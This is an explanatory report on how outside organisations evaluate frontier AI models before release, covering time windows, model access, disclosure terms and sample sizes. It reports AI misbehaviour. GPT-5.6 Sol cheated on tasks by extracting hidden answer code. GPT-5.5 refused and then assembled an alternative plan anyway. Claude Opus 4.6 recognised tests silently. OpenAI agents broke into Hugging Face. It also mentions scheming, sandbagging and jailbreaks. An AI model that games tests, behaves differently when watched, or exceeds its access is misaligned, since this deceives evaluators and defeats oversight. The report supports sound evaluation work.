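# Time and Access for Third-Party Evaluations of Frontier AI Models Before Release

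## What is a third-party evaluation before release?

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model, or a check on its developer's safety claims, by an organisation outside the company that built the model. Evaluations before release mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping users develop biological weapons or break into computer networks. They also look for misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, and for safeguards that a determined user can get around. The findings should inform the developer's decision about releasing the model to the public or to selected customers.

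An outside evaluator may have only days to test a model before release. The developer has access from the first day of training, which can run for months, and its staff may use the model for weeks before any customer does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026, but received four. The developer also sets the launch date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power, and outside testing remains mostly voluntary. A finding of "no dangerous capability" therefore means little unless the reader knows how long the evaluator had, which version of the model it could use and what data it could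 inspect.

### From checkpoint to release

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and most of the usual stages leading up to release were visible to the public. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points. Checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, so a test result for one may not hold for another. SecureBio, for example, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April and ran its question-and-answer tests only on the later one.

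The developer's own staff may already be using the model by then, a stage called internal deployment. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published an account of the model's safety on 7 April, according to the online summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. Internal use carries its own risks, and some developers now test for them. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends, before staff could use it. Outsiders sometimes get access this early too. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported.

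More often, outside evaluators start near the end, when the developer has a release candidate, which is the checkpoint it intends to release along with its safeguards. For GPT-5.5, this was the model plus controls that refuse risky cyber requests from ordinary users but allow them from vetted users, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes. SecureBio received checkpoints without the biological content filter. Its results are therefore good evidence of what the model knew, but SecureBio pointed out that they are poor evidence of how often the finished product would refuse.

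When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The contents list of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has separate entries for cyber tests by three outside parties and for a test by Apollo Research of whether the model hides its abilities. OpenAI (2026) also gathered feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the launch. They tried the model on real uses, which can reveal problems but is not a structured search for danger.

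A model can be released in stages. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also began with a limited-access release, and SecureBio tested its biology safeguards only after that release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. An evaluation "before release" may therefore take place before any customer has access or only before the general public does. The difference matters if the first customers can already do harm with the model.

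### Who does the testing

Third-party evaluation before release is a recent practice. OpenAI has given outside organisations early checkpoints since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of that year. In 2024 a critic who had reviewed the companies' public statements complained that they hardly used outside evaluators. According to the critic, METR seemed to have had no special access since those tests, and the one recent case of sharing before deployment, by Google DeepMind with the British government's AI Security Institute, was minimal. Governments then provided some of the missing testing. The British institute had been building a testing team since November 2023. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*,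 in its first year or so it signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, began joint testing and tested several models before deployment.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI systems can do on their own, especially in AI research. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR examined, among other things, whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms on a test. SecureBio focuses on biology. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, and SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken it.

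The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has the widest remit of these bodies. It listed its priorities as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards, and argued that a state body can draw on national-security knowledge that private evaluators lack. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, UK AISI has since also tested the model's alignment and how well overseers can monitor it. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), tested the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.5, as did Irregular, a private evaluator.

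Developers run far more tests than any of these organisations. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI companies' industry body, argues that outside assessment complements internal work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their own systems in depth. The point about knowledge is fair, but it leaves open who checks the internal teams. The evaluators are also not fully independent of the developers. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment that does not depend on their results, and some decline it. NPR reported that METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

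### Testing a model, checking results and auditing a company

"Evaluation" covers three jobs that need different things from the developer. The most familiar is testing the model itself. An evaluator may ask it questions, give it tasks, have experts probe it in conversation, or compare how well people do with and without its help.

For longer tasks, the evaluator needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act in many steps. In one of SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, the scaffold let the model write and run code and search genetic databases while it designed DNA fragments. The evaluator also has to do elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance. If a model fails a hacking task at the first attempt, an evaluator might reword the instructions, add a tool and let the model try ten times before recording a failure. The AI Security Institute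 admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would.

Evaluators want the transcript, the full record of one test run, because a score alone can mislead. On one task from a protein-design workflow, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run. But SecureBio found from the transcripts that in many of those runs the model then searched the web and put together an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria of the task it had refused. Counting only refusals would have made the model look safer than it was.

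Third-party evaluators also check the developer's own results. The Frontier Model Forum divides this work into replication, in which outsiders rerun key tests; methodology review, in which they examine whether a test measures what it is meant to; and holistic review, in which they follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. Each method misses some problems. Reviewers who read only the methodology will not notice a bug in the code that ran the test. Replication can expose the bug, but it requires a near-identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which developers often find hard to supply.

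OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. The company wanted to know whether a malicious user could train the model further until it became dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. It ran that training itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method because, it explained, few organisations outside the large companies have the equipment for such an experiment. The reasoning is sensible for that case, but it also means the outsiders were judging an experiment they could not have run themselves.

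The remaining job is to audit the company's practices. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, calls for independent assessment of companies' models, of how companies train, deploy and oversee them, and of serious incidents. METR has done some of this work by reviewing the risk reports in which Anthropic gives its own assessment of the dangers. A week with a model may be enough for a set of biology questions, but it cannot show whether employees follow the company's rules on monitoring. An auditor therefore needs documents and conversations with staff more than queries to a model. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team.

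### What the evaluator can reach

Specialists classify access by depth as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Google gave outside groups this kind of access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro, through a chat window and a programming interface. Grey-box access adds some internal values or fine-tuning (further training). An evaluator could, for instance, train the model on questions about viruses and see how much its answers improve. White-box access gives full access to the model's internals. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside, is to analyse internals during OpenAI's training runs.

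Whether access is black-box or white-box does not determine which version of the model evaluators test. Google's testers had only black-box access, yet they could turn the safety filters down or off. OpenAI had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. Removing the safeguards lets evaluators measure what the model could do for someone who defeats them. To measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, evaluators need them in place. SecureBio asks for both a version as close as possible to the one customers will get and one without safety filters or safety training.

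Evaluators can also use a model's written reasoning as evidence. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several organisations read the model's reasoning traces, since signs of sandbagging or scheming might appear nowhere else. By default, the company offers models that are public or ready for production, and it gives deeper access when an evaluation calls for it. Each extra degree of access makes the model easier to steal or tamper with.

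### Lateness on both sides

An evaluator who receives a model late has to leave out some of the work. NPR reported that SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Expert probing, studies with human participants and persistent efforts to elicit a model's capabilities are most at risk because they take longer than automated question sets. A short test can still find a serious weakness, but if it finds nothing, that may only mean that nobody had time to look properly.

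In the extreme case, an evaluator gets no access to the model before release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without giving it to UK AISI first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had received Mythos Preview in April, so The Next Web acknowledged that this might be a single decision rather than a policy. Later testing can still find problems, as eWeek noted, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

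Developers face the opposite problem when findings reach them late. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. The Decoder attributed this to a configuration issue, so lack of time was not the only cause. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix, and Transformer responded that the public had only the company's word for it. Neither statement shows that the fix failed, but more time between the fix and the launch would have given the institute a chance to resolve the configuration issue and test again.

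A developer also needs time to check whether a finding is real. Models give different answers from run to run, small changes in wording can shift a score, and the evaluator's code may contain mistakes. A company that learns of a weakness the day before launch can postpone, release a fix that nobody outside the company has tested, or launch anyway and hope the finding is wrong. The review of gpt-oss ran for several weeks, which left time to act on the assessors' comments. Those comments changed the final experiment, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

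## How much time and access have outside evaluators had?

Most outside evaluations whose length is public lasted between three working days and three weeks. Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the figures for models up to GPT-5.5, with quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models on the list, did the research, and Chen made spot checks and corrections. Chen advises anyone who needs verified figures to consult the original documents. Other sources support the entries for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5, but the rest depend on Chen's quotations.

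The table below adds later models to Chen's entries. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it also draws on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and a company survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. The newest figures come from NPR and two METR reports from 2026, one on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Claude Opus 5.5. Chen recorded durations more than technical details, so several rows lack the version or the kind of access. An "API" is a programming interface through which evaluators send queries and receive outputs.

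| Model and release | Evaluator | Time on record | Version and kind of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September (12 days) | Not given | Chen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September (6 days) | Not given | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week of work | Not given | Chen |
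| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not given | Chen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July; three weeks of work | Pre-release checkpoint; written reasoning | Chen; METR; Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September; under a week to evaluate | Early snapshot; API | Chen; Future of Life Institute; Charnock and colleagues |
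| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Under a week | Pre-release snapshot; API | Future of Life Institute; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks, from 4 November | Not given | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days, from 13 November | Not given | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | One-week window | Not given | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not given | Chen |
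| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | One-week window | Not given | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January; length of access not in the system card | Two checkpoints | Chen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April (8 days) | Two checkpoints without the biological content filter | Chen; SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No duration in METR's report | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version; raw written reasoning; API | METR |
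| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days, after agreeing on 5 | Pre-release version | NPR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | API | METR |

### What the figures measure

Some entries in the time column give the dates between which an evaluator could use the model, and others give the time it spent working. GPT-5 has both. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. There were exactly 20 weekdays from the first checkpoint to the day before the launch, the period that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But METR's evaluation took three weeks, and Chen could not tell from public information whether METR's access lasted until the launch. Counting the full four weeks as testing time therefore overstates it by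 about a week.

OpenAI's system card put METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini at 15 days, while METR wrote that it had "only three weeks". Both would be right if OpenAI counted working days, but the passages Chen quotes do not show whether it did. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday, so they included at most six weekdays. US CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Converting these figures to working days, where the dates allow it, would make comparisons more accurate.

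The published figures do not include staffing, though ten specialists may learn more in four days than two would in ten. Charnock and colleagues assume the same number of staff when they compare short and long evaluations, so a longer evaluation means more expert hours. That is reasonable for a general comparison, but the figures do not show whether it held in any particular case.

The earliest testing periods look longer than the recent ones, but the two are hard to compare. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch, so that period includes time spent on recruitment. Red-teamers used successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its release on 13 May, and continued until late June. Those dates cover a whole group of testers, and nobody has published how much access each one had. Google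 gave its outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

METR's evaluations allow a fairer comparison over time because the same organisation did them all. It had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Its time rose and then partly fell, rather than declining steadily. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's Opus models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, but two models are too few to show a trend. NPR's account of GPT-6 Astra is the most direct evidence of a shortened test, because SecureBio lost a day of its agreed testing period.

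### Early versions and limited views

Evaluators who start early often test a model that differs from the one customers get. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of longer windows, because a model may change a good deal in the last 20 business days before release. METR could test the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, avoiding this problem. It also had a version it calls "railfree", presumably without the usual guardrails.

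The table lists no evaluator with access to a model's internals. Evaluators mostly sent queries through an API and, for some OpenAI models, could also read the model's written reasoning. For GPT-5, OpenAI also gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement helps an evaluator judge whether its tests went badly wrong, but it does not let the evaluator inspect the internal results, so METR still had to trust OpenAI's comparison.

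Charnock and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that access to written reasoning and longer time frames had improved recent evaluations. They still found that evaluators received inconsistent access, limited information that they often could not verify, and days rather than weeks for testing. Their example of a short window is Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which they report less than a week in one passage and one week in another. This is consistent with UK AISI receiving the model seven days before launch. According to Chen, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround".

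### Why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and sandbagging, received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second on 26 January, ten days before the launch. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. Anthropic's system card does not give the length of Apollo's testing window.

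Apollo then declined to issue a formal assessment "at this stage". According to the system card passage that Chen quotes, it declined because it expected the experiments it would need to develop to take a significant amount of time.

Apollo probably needed new experiments because of the model's evaluation awareness, its ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, quotes Anthropic as finding an improvement over Opus 4.5 in how readily the model said that it was in a test. Anthropic warned that this might be misleading, because further analysis, some of it by outsiders, suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, so an evaluator looking for scheming would have to build more convincing tests. The link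 between evaluation awareness and Apollo's need for new experiments is an inference, since the passage in Chen's list mentions only the time that they would take.

Apollo made the lack of evidence visible by withholding an assessment. If it had run its existing tests and reported a good score, readers of the system card might have been reassured by a result in which Apollo itself had little confidence. Apollo could not make Anthropic wait for better evidence, and Anthropic released the model based on its other tests.

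After Opus 4.6 launched on 5 February, Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted copy of its Sabotage Risk Report, which assesses the danger that the model might covertly undermine the work it is given. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match the content of the second. The review let METR inspect material that no API test would have shown it. Because it took place after the launch, it could not inform the decision to release the model, though it could improve Anthropic's reasoning about a model already in use.

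### The models of mid and late 2026

METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, the longest window in the table for an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model the company's first release since calling for the industry to pace frontier development, and names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the outside evaluators. METR used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not assess the model's alignment.

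Anthropic determined that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", without naming the tester. METR said that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only the system card's summary could credit METR with a broader check than it performed.

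OpenAI gave METR more kinds of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR did not publish how many days it had. Besides the two versions of the model, METR received the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software for outside assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI described the testing before the model's general availability as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". The phrase covers both human red-teaming and automated tests, and readers can't tell from it how long any outside group had.

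Even with this access, METR could not produce a measurement that it trusted. It wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon came to about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, its estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

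METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Important evidence for this outside judgement therefore came from the developer. METR also said that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not show whether a model was learning to evade the developer's monitoring, because that question requires deep access to internal systems, which more days at the API would not have provided.

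Less information is available about the other large releases of 2026. The Next Web reported that UK AISI received Claude Mythos Preview in April, but the month alone is not enough to work out how long it had before release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of its evaluation reports, which on 23 November 2026 had no entry for Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Other organisations may have tested these models, as SecureBio did with Astra. Of the list's 15 entries, 12 describe partnerships with a developer, all involving models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

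### What companies reported to the Future of Life Institute

The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares how a wider group of eight companies works with outside evaluators, using public documents and the companies' self-reported survey answers. This part of the index records no external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The other five companies appear below.

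| Company and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access reported | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No maximum given | API, with no storage of test content | UK AISI and Apollo Research |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than two weeks, up to three | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Nine, including METR and SecureBio |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, up to five | Black-box, with safety filters off | None |
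| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No maximum given | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | A Chinese state research academy |

xAI and Google DeepMind reported the longest access, but their reports are the least verifiable because they did not name the organisations that received it. Outsiders therefore cannot ask those evaluators whether they had five weeks, how they used the time or what they found. OpenAI reported a shorter period and named nine groups, although one of them, Microsoft's red team, belongs to OpenAI's largest investor.

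METR says it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, but in its survey answer OpenAI put the longest continuous access at no more than three weeks. OpenAI may have counted only the period when METR was working, or METR's access may have had gaps. The survey's ranges are too broad to show which explanation is correct.

The answers also cover query limits, control over the testing, and when it finished. Google DeepMind capped its evaluators' queries, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers, whereas Z.ai reported no limit. Google's outside testers chose their own methods, but they handed over their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts rated the severity of the findings. OpenAI said that outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after it had deployed the model broadly inside the company, while xAI and Z.ai said that theirs finished before broad internal deployment.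 If a model might cause harm inside the developer's own systems, testing that starts after internal deployment is too late for part of the risk, however long it lasts.

### Who decides what becomes public

Chen could list only evaluations with a published duration and warned that many other models had outside testing of undisclosed length, so the entries may be unrepresentative. Anthropic has published unflattering details, disclosing in its Opus 4.6 system card that UK AISI had three working days and that Apollo decided to withhold an assessment. The undisclosed testing periods could therefore be longer or shorter than the published ones.

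Developers also influence what evaluators may report. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's evaluators may publish without approval if they independently test the released model. Findings from before release fall under a non-disclosure agreement and require OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text for confidential material but not judge METR's conclusions about risk, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

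*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses contracts with exit clauses, which allow a developer to keep adverse findings from the public, so that readers learn only that a review took place. Such a clause may encourage a hesitant company to take part, but it also means that readers cannot take silence after an evaluation as good news. METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, although the published text does not mark every place where METR left out supporting context. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours detailed reports over summaries because they let readers examine the reasoning and spot gaps.

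*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the wider result, which is that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. For access windows, this would be easy to fix. Developers could use a few lines of a system card to state the dates of access, the days worked, the number of staff and the checkpoint used. None of these details would reveal much about how the model works.

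### Did the findings change anything?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, is a systematic attempt to answer this from public evidence. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own published frameworks.

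For 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, they then checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases (86%). Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

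The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, falls into the same group as one that did nothing. Non-disclosure agreements make both outcomes likely, especially for problems that an evaluator reports privately before release. The study also covers academic work and is not limited to pre-release tests, so its percentage does not measure how often such a test changed a launch. Casper and his co-authors conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify.

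The result agrees with *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critic's post from June 2025 that predicted companies' evaluation results would have little practical effect on safeguards or on decisions about training and deployment. The post was an opinion about the companies' own evaluations, so the Belfer Center's data on outside evaluations do not prove it right. But given those data, it is up to developers to show more than 25 examples.

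OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI found a jailbreak, and revised its gpt-oss experiment after outside comments. It did not say in either case that it had postponed a release because of what outsiders found.

Companies have also become more cautious because of their own assessments. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks at launch because of the model's capabilities, according to the Anthropic system card. The company presents this as its own choice, so it isn't evidence that outside testing works, although outside results may have contributed to the company's view of the model.

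OpenAI also gives an internal reason for the clearest recent delay, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards, which it had tightened after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outsiders investigated the breach, with two days on site at first and six in total. Their findings may have influenced the new requirements, but OpenAI does not attribute the delay to them.

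## How long does a sound evaluation take?

A quick screening takes a few days, and a thorough assessment takes a month or more. The AI Security Institute gave rough timings for its early pilot, which sorted tests into three tiers. The lightest tier, automated tests, could finish within a few days, though quality checks and reporting brought the total to one or two weeks. If the automated tests showed a worrying rise in ability, the institute would spend one to two weeks on manual elicitation, new attack strategies and some expert probing. The deepest tier could take several weeks, because it included full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of how much the model helps human participants. Going through all three tiers in turn takes about a month at the shortest. The institute called the tiers a work in progress, and it had not established how often a light test misses something a deeper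 one would find.

### The stages and what each one waits for

The table below divides an evaluation of one dangerous behaviour into stages. The working days are illustrative and assume a team of four, an existing set of tasks and one complete rerun.

| Stage | Possible before the model arrives | Has to wait for | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and access | Contract, security checks, questions to the developer | A working connection to the model | 1 |
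| Adapting tasks and scaffolds; elicitation | Writing tasks, measuring human performance, rehearsing on an older model | The new model | 4 |
| Main runs and reading transcripts | Booking computing capacity, testing an automated reviewer | Fixed settings and a final checkpoint | 4 |
| Reruns | Nothing | A diagnosis of the fault, or a changed model | 4 |
| Writing up | The description of methods | Results | 2 |
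| Developer's factual check and corrections | A deadline for comments | A complete draft | 3 |

The example takes 18 working days in total, or 14 if nothing needs rerunning. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, according to a SecureBio disclosure that NPR quotes. A slow reply from the developer or a second faulty checkpoint would easily push the example past 20 days.

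Evaluators can save the most time at the start, provided they know that a model is coming. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If they still have to negotiate a contract with the developer, they lose days they could have spent preparing tasks. Evaluators can also send the developer questions early. METR sent OpenAI its questions on 5 November 2025, a day after it first got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and had answers to the most critical ones on 10 November. The questions included whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning. METR could run tests while it waited, but it relied on the answers for its conclusions about risk.

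Even well-prepared tasks need adjusting once the model arrives. The interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no setting for requesting several outputs at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each action. METR therefore allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit yet. Its staff also read failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Without those tasks, the model's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

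Elicitation has to come before the main runs, because an evaluator who changes the prompt or tools halfway can't compare earlier results with later ones. The AI Security Institute's elicitation covered prompts, sampling settings, further training, ways around the safeguards, and scaffolds. It used separate tasks for elicitation and testing, since tuning a model on the test tasks would overstate its ability. Evaluators therefore need two sets of tasks, and they can write both in advance.

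After that, experts can probe the model by hand while automated agents work through long tasks, and readers can start on the first transcripts before the last runs finish. Reruns are harder to schedule because a late change to the model can undo completed work. METR received a second checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November and learned on 11 November that it was the final one. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The published version's results for the final checkpoint all date from after the bug notice, when more than half of the two-week evaluation had already passed.

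Evaluators also need time for another round of testing to confirm a fix. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused to help design DNA that would evade the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every such request. SecureBio received new launch configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused the task all along, so the fix strengthened a second line of defence. The whole process took 15 weekdays, and SecureBio had its main finding to report within about the first five.

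### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model ever sabotages its user's work and sees no sabotage in *n* runs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* clean runs. For rare behaviours this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs. After only 50, a rate of nearly 6% is still plausible, and about 60% of such tests would miss a behaviour with a true rate of 1%.

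The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the reviewers recognise sabotage whenever it occurs, and that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

Suppose each of the 300 runs takes 8 hours and the evaluator can do 50 at once. The runs then take six batches, or 48 hours around the clock. If a person needs 20 minutes to read a transcript, reading all 300 takes 100 hours. Four people reading full-time for three 8-hour days have 96 hours. Three working days, the time UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, would therefore not quite be enough for them to read the transcripts for a single behaviour, even if all the transcripts were ready on the first morning. These inputs are also illustrative, and the next table shows the effect of changing them.

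| Case | Runs | Running time | Reading time | Working days for four readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 300 | 48 hours | 100 hours | 3.1 |
| Each run takes 24 hours and each transcript an hour | 300 | 144 hours | 300 hours | 9.4 |
| A rate limit allows only 20 runs at once | 300 | 120 hours | 100 hours | 3.1 |
| The model recognises half the runs as tests | 600 | 96 hours | 200 hours | 6.3 |
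| Five scenarios, each with 300 runs | 1,500 | 240 hours | 500 hours | 15.6 |

Longer agent tasks take more time to run, and their output takes more time to read. A rate limit, which caps how many queries an evaluator can send in a given time, slows only the runs, but it can also shrink the sample. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on the commercial version of a model may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

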